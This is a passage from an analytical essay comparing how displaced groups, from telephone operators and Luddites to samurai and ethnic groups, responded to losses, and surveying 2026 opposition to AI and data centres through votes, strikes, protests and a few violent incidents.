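The telephone companies faced much less trouble. In 1920 about one in fifty employed American women was a telephone operator, connecting calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, began replacing them with dial telephones in 1919 and finished in 1978. The best evidence comes from the first half of that period, before most of the welfare state existed, so it helps separate the effects of other jobs from those of public support.

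The operators resisted at first. In April 1919 they walked out across New England and won, as Mass Moments' *April 20, 1919* describes. Their union then opposed dial telephones, insisting that customers could not be trusted to dial their own numbers, and proposed shorter hours for everyone if the machines were introduced anyway. It struck again in 1923 and lost so badly that it collapsed. *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators* (2007), a review of four histories, adds that the company introduced the dial partly to break the union. Later telephone unions mostly accepted new machines and bargained over pay.

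In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used difference-in-differences to compare 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched to dial telephones by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost at once. But young women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have a job as before, because offices and restaurants hired more of them.

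Women already working as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them using family trees that genealogists had posted online, because most women changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had automated its telephone exchanges. Among operators of any age who still worked, automation raised the chance that they had moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points.

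Jobs were lost, but few women were left to organise against the cuts because so many had already quit. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, and each switch to dial service took two or three years to prepare. At that rate, if departures were spread evenly, between 64 and 78 per cent of the original staff would have gone before the change, close to the cut of up to 80 per cent that AT&T planned in its large cities. A company could therefore replace those who left with temporary staff and dismiss hardly anyone who expected a career.

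Something similar may explain why many clerical jobs have disappeared quietly since the 1980s. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that computers pushed many middle-skilled Americans into lower-paid work, but office by office and over decades. The workers who remained sometimes won limits on how the machines were used. *Resistance in the Digital Workplace*, a dissertation on telephone call centres, credits the workers' union with restricting surveillance and forced speed-ups.

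### What displaced places did at the polls

The clearest political reaction to job loss has come in elections. Chinese imports eliminated at least two million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, by one widely cited estimate, and hit some towns far harder than others because towns specialise in different industries. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi used these differences to compare voting in more and less exposed places from 2000 to 2016.

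A simple comparison could mislead, because an American industry that was failing for other reasons would also attract imports. Autor and colleagues therefore used China's sales to other rich countries as an instrumental variable. If Chinese furniture was also selling well in Germany and Australia, the cause was probably China's growing efficiency rather than a weakness specific to North Carolina.

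More exposed counties moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections. In congressional elections, the effect depended on the area's racial makeup. Exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Both became less likely to elect moderate Democrats.

In a companion note, the researchers calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and so the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. A small shift in votes would have been enough, because Donald Trump won each state by less than 0.8 percentage points. If one voter in 200 had changed sides, the result would have been reversed. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen reached the same conclusion about the same three states in *Political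 Machinery* (2018), but attributed the result to industrial robots. Both can be right, because the election was so close that almost any cause that moved a few votes was decisive.

Robots had a similar effect in Europe. In a 2021 article, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's exposure to robots, they estimated which jobs someone of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread, because people whom robots had already pushed out of a factory would look safe if judged by their current jobs. They combined this with how easily a robot could do each job and how fast the country was installing robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to vote for the radical right, even after the researchers allowed for their views on immigration and their cultural conservatism.

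Radical-right parties campaigned mainly against immigration, not automation. Voters may not have known why they were losing their jobs, but information alone does not seem to redirect their anger. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments in which some American workers read about the threat of automation. The reading convinced them of the threat but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. People can vote against a technology only when it is on the ballot, as data centres were in parts of the United States in 2026.

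Voting also seems to satisfy people even when it does not bring the jobs back. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found that the tariffs Trump imposed in 2018 and 2019 did not raise employment in the places they were meant to protect, and that other countries' retaliation reduced it elsewhere. But voters in the protected places became more likely to support Trump in 2020. In Gurr's terms, a government that takes people's side may ease their sense of deprivation without making them better off.

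### Ballots were not enough by themselves

American history suggests that the right to vote alone does not explain the decline in violence. Nearly all white men in the United States could vote before the Civil War, yet the country later had some of the deadliest labour disputes in the industrial world. Philip Taft and Philip Ross, who surveyed these disputes in 1969, counted more than 700 deaths, most of them before the Second World War.

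The dockworkers show the change within one workforce. In July 1934, during a strike for union recognition, police in San Francisco shot two men dead, and the city's workers responded with a general strike. By 1960 the dockworkers were negotiating peacefully over a far greater threat to their jobs. They had the vote both times, but by 1960 they also had a union that employers had to bargain with and an arbitrator whom both sides accepted. Taft and Ross likewise thought that violence declined because a 1935 law made employers recognise unions. But unemployment insurance came in the same year and full employment followed during the war, so the law cannot explain the whole decline.

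Some evidence suggests that income support reduces the electoral backlash against job loss. Yotam Margalit found in 2011 that American presidents lost votes where foreign competition destroyed jobs, but lost fewer where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and aid. Conversely, Thiemo Fetzer showed in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) that support for the anti-EU UK Independence Party rose most where the British government's welfare cuts after 2010 fell hardest. He calculated that Remain could have won the 2016 referendum without those cuts.

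These studies measure votes, so they show that aid reduces anger, not that it prevents violence. *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), by Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth, comes nearer to that. They counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in Europe from 1919 to 2008. An earlier summary of their results gives these figures:

| Change in public spending | Unrest, events per country per year |
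|---|---|
| Increase | Fewer than 1.5 |
| Cut of at least 1% of national income | Nearly 2 |
| Cut of at least 5% of national income | More than 3 |

Governments often cut spending in recessions, which could cause unrest on their own, but Ponticelli and Voth found that poor growth did not explain the link between cuts and unrest. Their count is less useful here because it combines peaceful marches with riots and murders. They also found that democracies and autocracies reacted to cuts in broadly similar ways, while countries with stronger legal checks on their rulers had less unrest. This again suggests that elections alone do little to prevent unrest.

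Policing has also changed. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and hanged some of them. During the 1984 miners' strike, police forces from all over the country sent officers to the coalfields and turned back cars full of pickets miles from any pit. A modern rioter is far more likely to be caught or stopped but faces a much lighter punishment, and protesters have less reason to seek revenge when their friends are fined rather than hanged.

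Age may also be part of the explanation, since older populations tend to riot less. About two in five people in England in the 1820s were under 15, more than twice the share today. But all of these conditions changed together in the same few countries, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Researchers have linked falls in income to civil war in poorer states, which have fewer of these conditions.

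### Harm turned inward

A group can suffer great harm without fighting other groups. Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported in 2015 that the death rate of middle-aged white Americans had been rising since the late 1990s, while middle-aged death rates fell in other rich countries. Suicide, drug overdoses and alcoholic liver disease accounted for much of the increase. Deaths from these three causes, known as "deaths of despair", rose from about 65,000 in 1995 to 158,000 in 2017 and were concentrated among people without a university degree.

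Case and Deaton blame overdose deaths on the long decline of working-class life, including wages, marriage and churches. Critics point out that overdoses depend heavily on which drugs are for sale. Plant closures test the effect of job loss more directly. Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues (2020) compared American manufacturing counties where a car assembly plant had closed with those where plants stayed open. Five years after a closure, deaths from opioid overdoses were 85 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been.

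No study has shown that self-harm has replaced rioting, and the weavers and farm labourers must have had their own suicides and heavy drinkers whom nobody counted. But a transition in which the losers attack nobody can still kill many of them, and it could easily count as peaceful under Barnett's definition.

### Taxi drivers and Yellow Vests

France has elections, strong unions, a large police force and one of the world's most generous welfare states, but it has still had violent protests over lost livelihoods. On 25 June 2015, nearly 3,000 taxi drivers blocked roads to the airports and stations of Paris. Some overturned or burned cars they believed were working for UberPop, a cheap service that used drivers without a taxi licence. They damaged about 70 vehicles. Uber suspended the service eight days later.

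Taxi drivers are unusual among modern displaced workers in three ways, none of which applied to typists whose firms bought word processors. Many drivers had paid around €200,000 for a licence that was suddenly losing its value, so their loss was large and easy to quantify. They could paralyse a city without anyone's help, and they met their competitors on the street every day.

The Yellow Vests, who began blocking French roads in November 2018, were angry about a fuel tax rather than job losses. The tax fell hardest on people who lived far from cities and needed a car. Nearly 300,000 people turned out on the first day. Over the following weeks, some of them burned cars, ransacked the museum inside the Arc de Triomphe and put more than half of the country's speed cameras out of action. About eleven people died, mostly in traffic accidents at the roadblocks, and thousands of protesters and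 police were injured. The average protester was about 45, which fits poorly with the theory that ageing countries are calm.

They also had no party or union to speak for them, and most distrusted both. The government therefore had nobody to bargain with and made concessions publicly. By 10 December President Macron had cancelled the tax increase and promised about €10 billion in tax cuts and income support. A more orderly movement might not have won as much so quickly.

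New York's taxi drivers lost more than the Parisian drivers did, but they didn't burn anything. A cab permit there sold for over $1 million in 2014 and less than $200,000 four years later, which left many owners with loans they could never repay. Several drivers killed themselves in 2018. In autumn 2021, others camped outside City Hall and went on hunger strike for 15 days, until the city agreed to guarantee their loans and have the debts reduced.

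## Which conditions separated accommodation from conflict?

New York's taxi drivers lost more than those in Paris but did not burn cars as the Paris drivers did, so the size of a loss does not by itself explain who turns to violence. The historical cases suggest six other conditions that might: how quickly the loss came, whether people could move to another position, whether anyone offered compensation they could trust, whether the group had a lawful way to defend itself, whether it was able to fight, and how strong the state was.

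The last column of the table gives the most violent thing members of each group did. It leaves out violence by the state or the group's opponents.

| Group | Speed of loss | Exit | Credible compensation | Lawful voice | Capacity for force | State | Highest level of violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Fairly fast | Poor | None | Almost none | Low | Strong | Killing, by a few |
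| Swing labourers | Fast | Poor away from towns | None | Almost none | Low | Strong, slow to act | Property destruction |
| Handloom weavers | Slow | Poor | None | Petitions, ignored | Low | Strong | Property destruction, in short outbreaks |
| British landowners | Slow | Good for many | Some, mainly in Ireland | Very strong until 1911 | Some | Strong | Lawful politics; armed preparations over Ulster |
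| British slaveholders | Fast, on a set date | Good for absentees | Yes | Strong | Very low | Strong | Property destruction |
| American slaveholders | Feared, not yet felt | Little used | None | Strong until 1860 | High | Weak in the South | Civil war |
| Samurai | Fast | Good for about a third | In part | Weak | High in Satsuma | Growing | Civil war, by a minority |
| Russian nobles | Gradual | Fair | Yes | Strong | Low | Strong army, few officials | Assault, outside the Polish rising |
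| Chinese examination candidates | Overnight | Good for the rich | None | Almost none | Low | Weak | Armed revolt, by very few |
| West Coast dockers | Slow | Early retirement | Yes | Strong | Low | Strong | Strikes |
| British miners | Fast | Poor | Redundancy pay | Votes and a union | Low | Strong | Killing, by two men |

Several of these grades are open to dispute. Capacity for force is the hardest to grade fairly, because anyone who knows that a group went to war will tend to rate that group as strong.

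### Speed and exit

The weavers and the farm labourers of 1830 lived under the same government, few of them could vote, and nobody compensated them. But the weavers' pay fell over many years, while the labourers' could fall in a single season, and the labourers broke machines in far more places. Speed may not fully explain this difference, because threshing machines were also easier to reach. They stood in barns near the labourers' homes, whereas power looms were in factories that the owners could guard.

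The speed of a transition explains how elites responded less well. Japan's lords lost their domains almost overnight and did not fight, while American slaveholders went to war over a loss they expected the free states to impose over the following decades.

None of the eleven groups fought as a whole when most of its members had a better alternative. But a lack of alternatives didn't always lead to violence, since the weavers had few and mostly petitioned. Comparisons within a single group are better evidence than a comparison of Japan with Britain, because fewer other conditions differ. For instance, threshing machines caused less rioting near manufacturing towns. Yamada's claim that government jobs kept the samurai quiet still needs to be tested this way.

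### Compensation and lawful voice

British and American slaveholders differed in both compensation and their chance of winning a war, so comparing them cannot show which mattered. Delaware's slaveholders refused to sell and still did not rebel, which suggests that weakness can keep a group peaceful without payment, though they had little slavery to defend.

Satsuma is a counterexample from the other direction, since its samurai received unusually large payments for their province's population and rebelled anyway.

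The dockers and the miners both belonged to strong unions, and both were offered money to give up jobs. The dockers could still close the ports if the employers broke the deal, while the miners had little leverage left once the government had stockpiled coal. Compensation seems to have worked best when the people receiving it kept some leverage. Even the dockers' accommodation did not last indefinitely, and they struck in 1971 after giving up their guarantee.

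Having a lawful say in politics did not reliably prevent violence either. American slaveholders had great influence over the federal government until 1860, and seven of their states seceded after one lost election. On a smaller scale, some British peers helped Ulster's unionists to arm against Home Rule, but only after the Lords had lost their veto and the Conservatives had lost three elections. The weavers, who had never been able to block anything in Parliament, reacted less violently to being ignored than the slaveholders and peers did to losing control. A group may therefore be more dangerous just after it loses political power than if it never had any.

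The Russian nobles are a partial exception. They could not stop emancipation, but they kept enough influence over its terms to make revolt unattractive.

### Who could have won

The samurai are the cleanest comparison in the table. The same decree ended their stipends everywhere, in the same year and on the same scale, yet the only full-scale war broke out in Satsuma. Samurai there had their own weapons and organisation, so the means to fight explain where the war broke out much better than the loss of stipends does.

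All three groups that produced a civil war or an armed revolt had either a regional base with weapons or a failing central government to attack. Ulster in 1914 came close to war, and it had a regional base with weapons and faced army officers who did not want to march against it. The other groups had neither a base nor a failing government to attack. But Satsuma lost within eight months, so its samurai must have either fought despite poor odds or misjudged their chances.

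The chance of winning explains machine-breaking much less well. Luddites and Swing rioters could not have defeated the army and did not try to. Breaking machines required only hammers, a machine within walking distance, and neighbours who would not inform on them. Destroying property also appealed to people who had no other way to hurt an employer. The dockers could hurt employers far more by striking, so they had no reason to destroy cranes.

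### How much eleven cases can establish

The American slaveholders resisted violently and the dockers did not, so neither peaceful accommodation nor violent resistance is universal among displaced groups.

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often displaced groups fight. Three of the eleven reached civil war or armed revolt. Even in a random sample of displaced groups, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 6 and 61 per cent. This sample was not random, since most of the cases are famous, and groups that riot leave more court records than groups that quietly find other work, as the telephone operators did.

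Isolating one condition is just as hard. Six conditions with two possible values each can combine in 64 ways, and eleven cases cover at most eleven of them. Larger datasets can do better, but most cover ethnic groups, commodity prices or revolutionary movements, none of which is quite the same as a displaced trade or class.

### Groups that had recently lost power

Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, tried to cover every politically relevant ethnic group in 155 countries between 1946 and 2005. Nearly a hundred experts helped them judge how much control each group's leaders had over the presidency, the cabinet, the senior civil service and the army. They recorded when fighting between the government and rebels acting for the group passed 25 battle deaths in a year. The data cover 29,519 group-years (one group in one year), and a new conflict began in 146 of them.

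| Position of the group | New conflicts, % of group-years |
|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 0.31 |
| Junior partner in government | 0.34 |
| Outside government, with regional autonomy | 0.24 |
| Powerless | 0.60 |
| Actively discriminated against | 0.93 |

Groups with regional autonomy were as peaceful as groups in government. This fits the idea that a durable share of power makes a settlement easier to trust, although governments may grant autonomy mainly to groups that were already peaceful.

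The best statistical evidence that losing power leads to violence comes from Cederman and colleagues, who found that a group whose position had worsened in the previous two years faced about 5.3 times the risk of conflict. The result held when they compared groups within the same country, when they used periods from one to five years instead of two, and when they counted only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

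The evidence also suggests that most groups that lose power do not fight. Groups that shared power became involved in a new conflict in 27 of 8,241 group-years, or 0.33 per cent. If losing power multiplies that risk by 5.3, it is still less than 2 per cent a year. A group that fell out of government altogether would also face the added risk of exclusion, and multiplying the two effects gives a risk of roughly 5 per cent a year.

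The estimate has two main weaknesses. Conflicts started by groups inside government were rare, and only two of them followed a recent demotion, a coup in Cameroon in 1984 and one in Togo in 1991. Causation may also run the other way, because a ruler who expects a group to rebel may remove its leaders from office first. The estimate also covers only the loss of political positions, so a group that kept its ministers while its members' wages collapsed would not count as having lost anything.

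### When a demand turns into a war

The same data cannot show whether losing power causes anger or leads people who are already angry to turn violent. Germann and Sambanis (2020) studied the two steps separately in *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination*. They first examined which ethnic groups began to demand self-rule peacefully, and then which of those peaceful movements turned violent.

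Of 464 movements for self-rule between 1945 and 2012, about 90 per cent began peacefully and two-thirds never used violence. Among the movements with matching data on political power, those that turned violent had pressed their claims peacefully for nine years on average.

| Position of the group | Peaceful claim begins, % of group-years | Peaceful claim first turns violent, % of group-years |
|---|---|---|
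| Represented in government | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| Excluded from government | 1.04 | 1.79 |
| No loss of autonomy in the past two years | 0.76 | 1.50 |
| Lost autonomy in the past two years | 7.60 | 13.95 |

A recent loss of autonomy was associated with a roughly tenfold rise at both steps. But the estimate for escalation rests on just 6 cases in 43 group-years, and it is no longer statistically significant once Germann and Sambanis allow for differences between countries. The evidence is firmer when they include movements that had been violent before. Losses of autonomy dating as far back as 1800 still predicted peaceful claims, but did not clearly predict violence once they adjusted for other factors.

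Exclusion from government, by contrast, was only weakly linked to new demands for self-rule, but after adjustment it raised the yearly risk of a first turn to violence from 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. Germann and Sambanis suggest that groups without allies in government have less to gain from peaceful politics. An earlier two-step study had found that exclusion led to disputes but not to violence. Germann and Sambanis think that study went wrong by analysing whole countries and by using data that left out protests the government considered acceptable, which were the least likely to escalate.

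Low national income helped to predict which movements would turn violent, but mountains, large populations and oil, which researchers often use to explain civil wars, did not. This counts against the simplest version of the argument that opportunity matters more than grievance. It provides less evidence about weapons and organisation, which the study did not measure directly.

Whether exclusion leads to war may depend largely on how the government responds. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) traces the events that led to 15 civil wars after the Cold War. In nine of them, an excluded group organised first, and war followed when the government either attacked the group indiscriminately or switched between concessions and refusals. In the other six, earlier fighting had caused the exclusion, which is a reason to treat the statistical link between exclusion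 and civil war with caution.

All 15 cases were wars, so they cannot show how often the same responses did not lead to war, which is the selection problem Geddes described. But the finding about inconsistent governments fits the Swing riots, which spread after Kent's magistrates punished the first machine-breakers lightly and ended after the army arrived.

### When incomes fall

Separate evidence on economic losses comes from Colombia, where guerrillas, paramilitaries and the army were fighting a long civil war. In a 2013 article, Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas studied more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, using changes in world prices, which no Colombian village could influence. They tested whether a fall in the coffee price changed violence differently in places that grew a lot of coffee than in places that grew little or none. They used rainfall and temperature to predict where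 coffee would grow, in case farmers had avoided planting it in dangerous areas.

The price of coffee fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. This led to 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks, 22 per cent more clashes and 14 per cent more deaths in the average Colombian coffee-growing municipality than in places without coffee. Wages and working hours also fell more where farmers grew more coffee. Dube and Vargas concluded that people had less to lose by joining an armed group when there was less paid work. They used satellite data to reject another explanation, that coffee growers had switched to coca and attracted drug gangs.

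Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality increased by 14 per cent. Oil employs few people, so a boom hardly raises wages, but the boom gives local governments more money for armed groups to steal. The pattern held for other exports, with violence rising when the prices of sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco fell, and when those of coal and gold rose.

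Economic loss made Colombia's coffee workers easier to recruit for armed groups that were already fighting over something else. The workers were not resisting their displacement, since joining a paramilitary group would not raise the price of coffee. A transition could therefore increase violence even if none of the people it displaced tried to reverse it.

Guardado (2014), in *Land Tenure, Price Shocks and Insurgency*, found that falling coffee prices also increased violence in Peru between 1980 and 2000. Guerrillas accounted for most of the increase, which was larger in districts where individual land ownership was common. Communal land may have spread the losses, much as the English commons seem to have done for farm labourers, but districts with different forms of ownership probably differed in other ways too.

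It is less clear that falling incomes can start a war. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) studied the export prices of whole countries and found no effect on new conflicts, even after large shocks in high-risk countries. Rising prices were only weakly linked to shorter and less deadly wars.

Antonio Ciccone reanalysed the same data in *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak*, a 2018 discussion paper, and found that falling prices did spark civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa, and elsewhere after 1980. The results differ because the studies weight exports differently. If coffee makes up 60 per cent of a country's exports and its price halves while other prices stay the same, the country's export prices fall by 30 per cent on average. But if growers have already cut production because they expect fighting, coffee's share may be down to 20 per cent, and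 a researcher who updates the weights will record a fall of only 10 per cent. This could hide the largest shocks in the countries closest to war. Ciccone avoided the problem by keeping the weights fixed, though fixed weights gradually go out of date.

In a 2021 meta-analysis of 46 natural experiments on commodity prices, Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin found the same contrast as in Colombia: higher farm prices reduced conflict, while higher oil prices increased it. The evidence that lost income worsens existing conflicts is therefore fairly good. Whether it also appears to start civil wars depends on technical choices in the analysis, about which economists still disagree.

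### Campaigns with and without weapons

A group that decides to resist must also choose whether to use violence. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent.

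Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number of participants. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, four times as many as the average violent one, because far more people are willing to march or strike than to take up arms. A large movement can stop the economy from working, and soldiers are more reluctant to fire on crowds that may include their relatives.

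Chenoweth and Stephan classed the Iranian Revolution and the first Palestinian intifada as nonviolent because most participants were unarmed, although crowds in both threw stones and burned property. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley argued in 2018 that this classification hides the role of riots. They found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004. Many of the campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan classed as nonviolent would reach the level of property destruction on the five-level scale used for the historical cases.

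Selection is also a problem. Peaceful movements that the police crush in their first week never reach 1,000 people, so the data may leave out many failures. Movements may also stay peaceful because they expect to win, for example when the army is already wavering. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, though violent ones had done even worse.

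The comparison is still useful for understanding displaced groups, because it suggests that violence is not usually the more powerful option for people with numbers and leverage. The weavers had numbers but were losing leverage, as employers could increasingly do without their labour. Though few, the dockers had leverage because they could close the ports along a coast.

### Ranking the conditions

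The evidence supports a rough order, with the conditions most closely linked to violence at the top.

| Condition | Link with grievance | Link with violence |
|---|---|---|
| Means to fight, against a weak or divided state | Little | Strong for civil war, weak for machine-breaking |
| Recent loss of political power | Strong | Strong |
| No effective voice in government | Moderate | Fairly strong |
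| Poor exit | Moderate | Moderate |
| Rapid loss of income | Strong | Moderate, and clearest where a war is already under way |
| No credible compensation | Moderate | Uncertain |

The means to fight come first because every displaced group has lost something, so loss alone cannot explain which groups turn to violence. The samurai all lost their stipends together, and weapons and organisation separated Satsuma from the rest. The second condition has the best statistical support, so a reader who gives more weight to large datasets than to historical cases could reasonably put it first.

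Lost income ranks below lost power partly because they tend to provoke different kinds of violence. Workers who lost wages broke machines and occasionally killed someone. The groups that started wars were trying to keep or gain control of a government, even when money was also at stake.

Compensation is last because the evidence for it is poor, though no one has shown that it fails. Most of the groups that received it were too weak to fight. Only two groups had real military strength. American slaveholders were offered no compensation before the war, and Satsuma's samurai rebelled despite receiving bonds, so these cases are too few to show whether compensation prevents violence. A better test would compare similar groups facing the same loss, only some of which were compensated. Margalit did something close to this for American workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, but measured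 votes because hardly any of them had resorted to violence.

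## How are people resisting AI now?

Judging by the historical cases, opposition to AI in the United States should be mostly peaceful. Americans can vote, few of them have lost a job to AI so far, and unlike Satsuma's samurai, AI's opponents have no armed region behind them. Up to late 2026, they have mostly used lawful politics and have won dozens of local votes, though a few people have smashed windows, threatened officials or attacked homes. Most opponents seem to be worried about something other than a job they have already lost, so their behaviour is limited evidence of how displaced groups respond.

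### Voting against data centres

AI systems run in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, American towns voted on 41 measures about building them. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of these, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) supports the count, quoting CNBC, which found 41 measures in ten states, and Bloomberg, which found only one town in favour. That town, Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

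Ohio held 21 of the votes, and several towns there passed bans or strict limits with more than 70 per cent of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Citizens had started more than half of the measures, and 77 per cent of voters rejected data centres overall (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

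Local votes on data centres overrepresent places that oppose them, because a town where nobody objects has no reason to hold a vote. The bias seems small in this case. An NBC exit poll found that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community, and Gallup had found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed one in their area, with 48 per cent of Americans strongly opposed (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

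The movement against data centres grew quickly in 2026. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved limits on future projects by about two to one in the nation's first anti-data-centre referendum (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). At that time, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five local measures for the whole year. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres permanently by 10,321 votes to 1,362. By August, more than 500 towns had restricted them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*.

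In July New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centres. The candidates who won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Maine in November had all called for a pause in construction. One issue seldom decides an election for governor, as Ruddock points out, but 56 per cent of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. Abroad, Amsterdam has banned new data centres until at least 2030, and Germany allows new ones above a certain size in only two places.

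National law has changed much less. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause the development of advanced systems. The bill has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

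Many Americans dislike both AI and nearby data centres, though people can object to a data centre without disliking AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that most Americans polled in October thought AI was bad for society. An Economist/YouGov poll found that 68 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. Because this concern is common in both parties, opponents of AI can find politicians to support them almost anywhere, which gives them a lawful political voice that the handloom weavers never had.

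### Strikes, contracts and trespass

The workers who have resisted AI most effectively belong to strong unions. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract stopped studios from making them use AI or crediting it as a writer. Video game actors struck from July 2024 to June 2025 and won a rule that companies must get their consent before making digital copies of them. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts walked out for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and the contract they approved in February 2025 bans fully automated port equipment.

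Of AI's current opponents, these workers are most like earlier displaced groups, because they were defending their own jobs against a machine. Like the West Coast dockers, they could stop production and accepted new technology on conditions. Most people in threatened occupations can't do the same. Only about 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and a customer service agent who walks out may only hasten the switch to a chatbot.

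Other opponents have broken the law or risked their own health without damaging property. In September 2025 an activist who feared human extinction went on hunger strike outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic. On 6 November 2026 protesters in Amsterdam broke into the construction site of a Microsoft data centre. A coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centers had planned 16 protests in 16 countries for that day and the next, according to International Business Times' *Backlash Against Data Centers Grows. Protesters Broke Into a Microsoft Construction Site* (2026). The coalition said it did not oppose building data centres but wanted large projects halted until there were clear rules. The site's owner asked the protesters to leave safely and discuss their concerns. Microsoft said it understood people's worries but did not condone unlawful acts.

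In the United States, police have arrested residents at public meetings about data centres, as Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*. Arrests are a poor measure of unrest because they depend on how much disruption a council will tolerate. For example, police in one Kansas city reportedly arrested a teacher for clapping during a hearing.

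### Vandalism, threats and attacks

A few people have gone further. The table lists the most serious incidents of 2026 and the motives that reporters, police or prosecutors have described.

| Date | Incident | Apparent motive | Legal outcome reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Shots fired into an Indianapolis councillor's home | A note opposing data centres | None |
| 10 April | Firebomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive | Fear of human extinction | One man charged |
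| June | Foiled plot against an event at the White House | Several grievances, including data centres' use of water | Five people charged |
| July | Attack on a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands | Electricity use and the power of the very rich | None |
| September | Vandalism of two AI buildings in Montreal | Graffiti calling for people to burn data centres | One person questioned and released |

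The clearest example of property destruction is in Montreal, where police believe that about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. Vandals also damaged an AI company's building nearby. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions, according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026).

Both April attacks targeted people's homes. One was the home of Ron Gibson, the Indianapolis councillor, who had voted for a data centre in his district. The other was the home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Prosecutors say the man accused of attacking Altman's home then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Investigators reported finding a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. Neither set of allegations had been established in court when *Beyond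 Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), an article on AI and political violence, appeared later that month.

The White House plot is harder to classify because AI was not the group's only complaint. Prosecutors charged five people with conspiracy to commit murder, and the group also objected to government corruption and American support for Israel, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026). Counting the plot as resistance to AI would exaggerate how much violence AI has provoked.

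The five incidents destroyed property but killed no one, though the shooting and the firebombing could easily have killed someone. Five is a tiny number by historical standards. The Luddites carried out at least 100 attacks in the English Midlands alone, in a country with far fewer people.

Threats are much more common than attacks. In May 2026 Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned at a public meeting because of death threats over a huge data centre that OpenAI and Oracle were planning. The township's board had at first voted against rezoning farmland for it, but the dispute ended in a settlement and construction went ahead. In the historical cases, the failure of a lawful refusal often preceded violence, but most Saline residents did nothing worse than campaign to recall the officials.

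The Soufan Center, a research group that studies political violence, spent a year collecting posts about data centres from X and Reddit. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) reports that hundreds of posts and comments contained threatening language, a small fraction of the opposition the researchers found. Most of the direct threats were aimed at buildings and equipment. Many other threatening posts were jokes or memes with no clear target, and nobody can reliably tell from a post whether its writer is serious.

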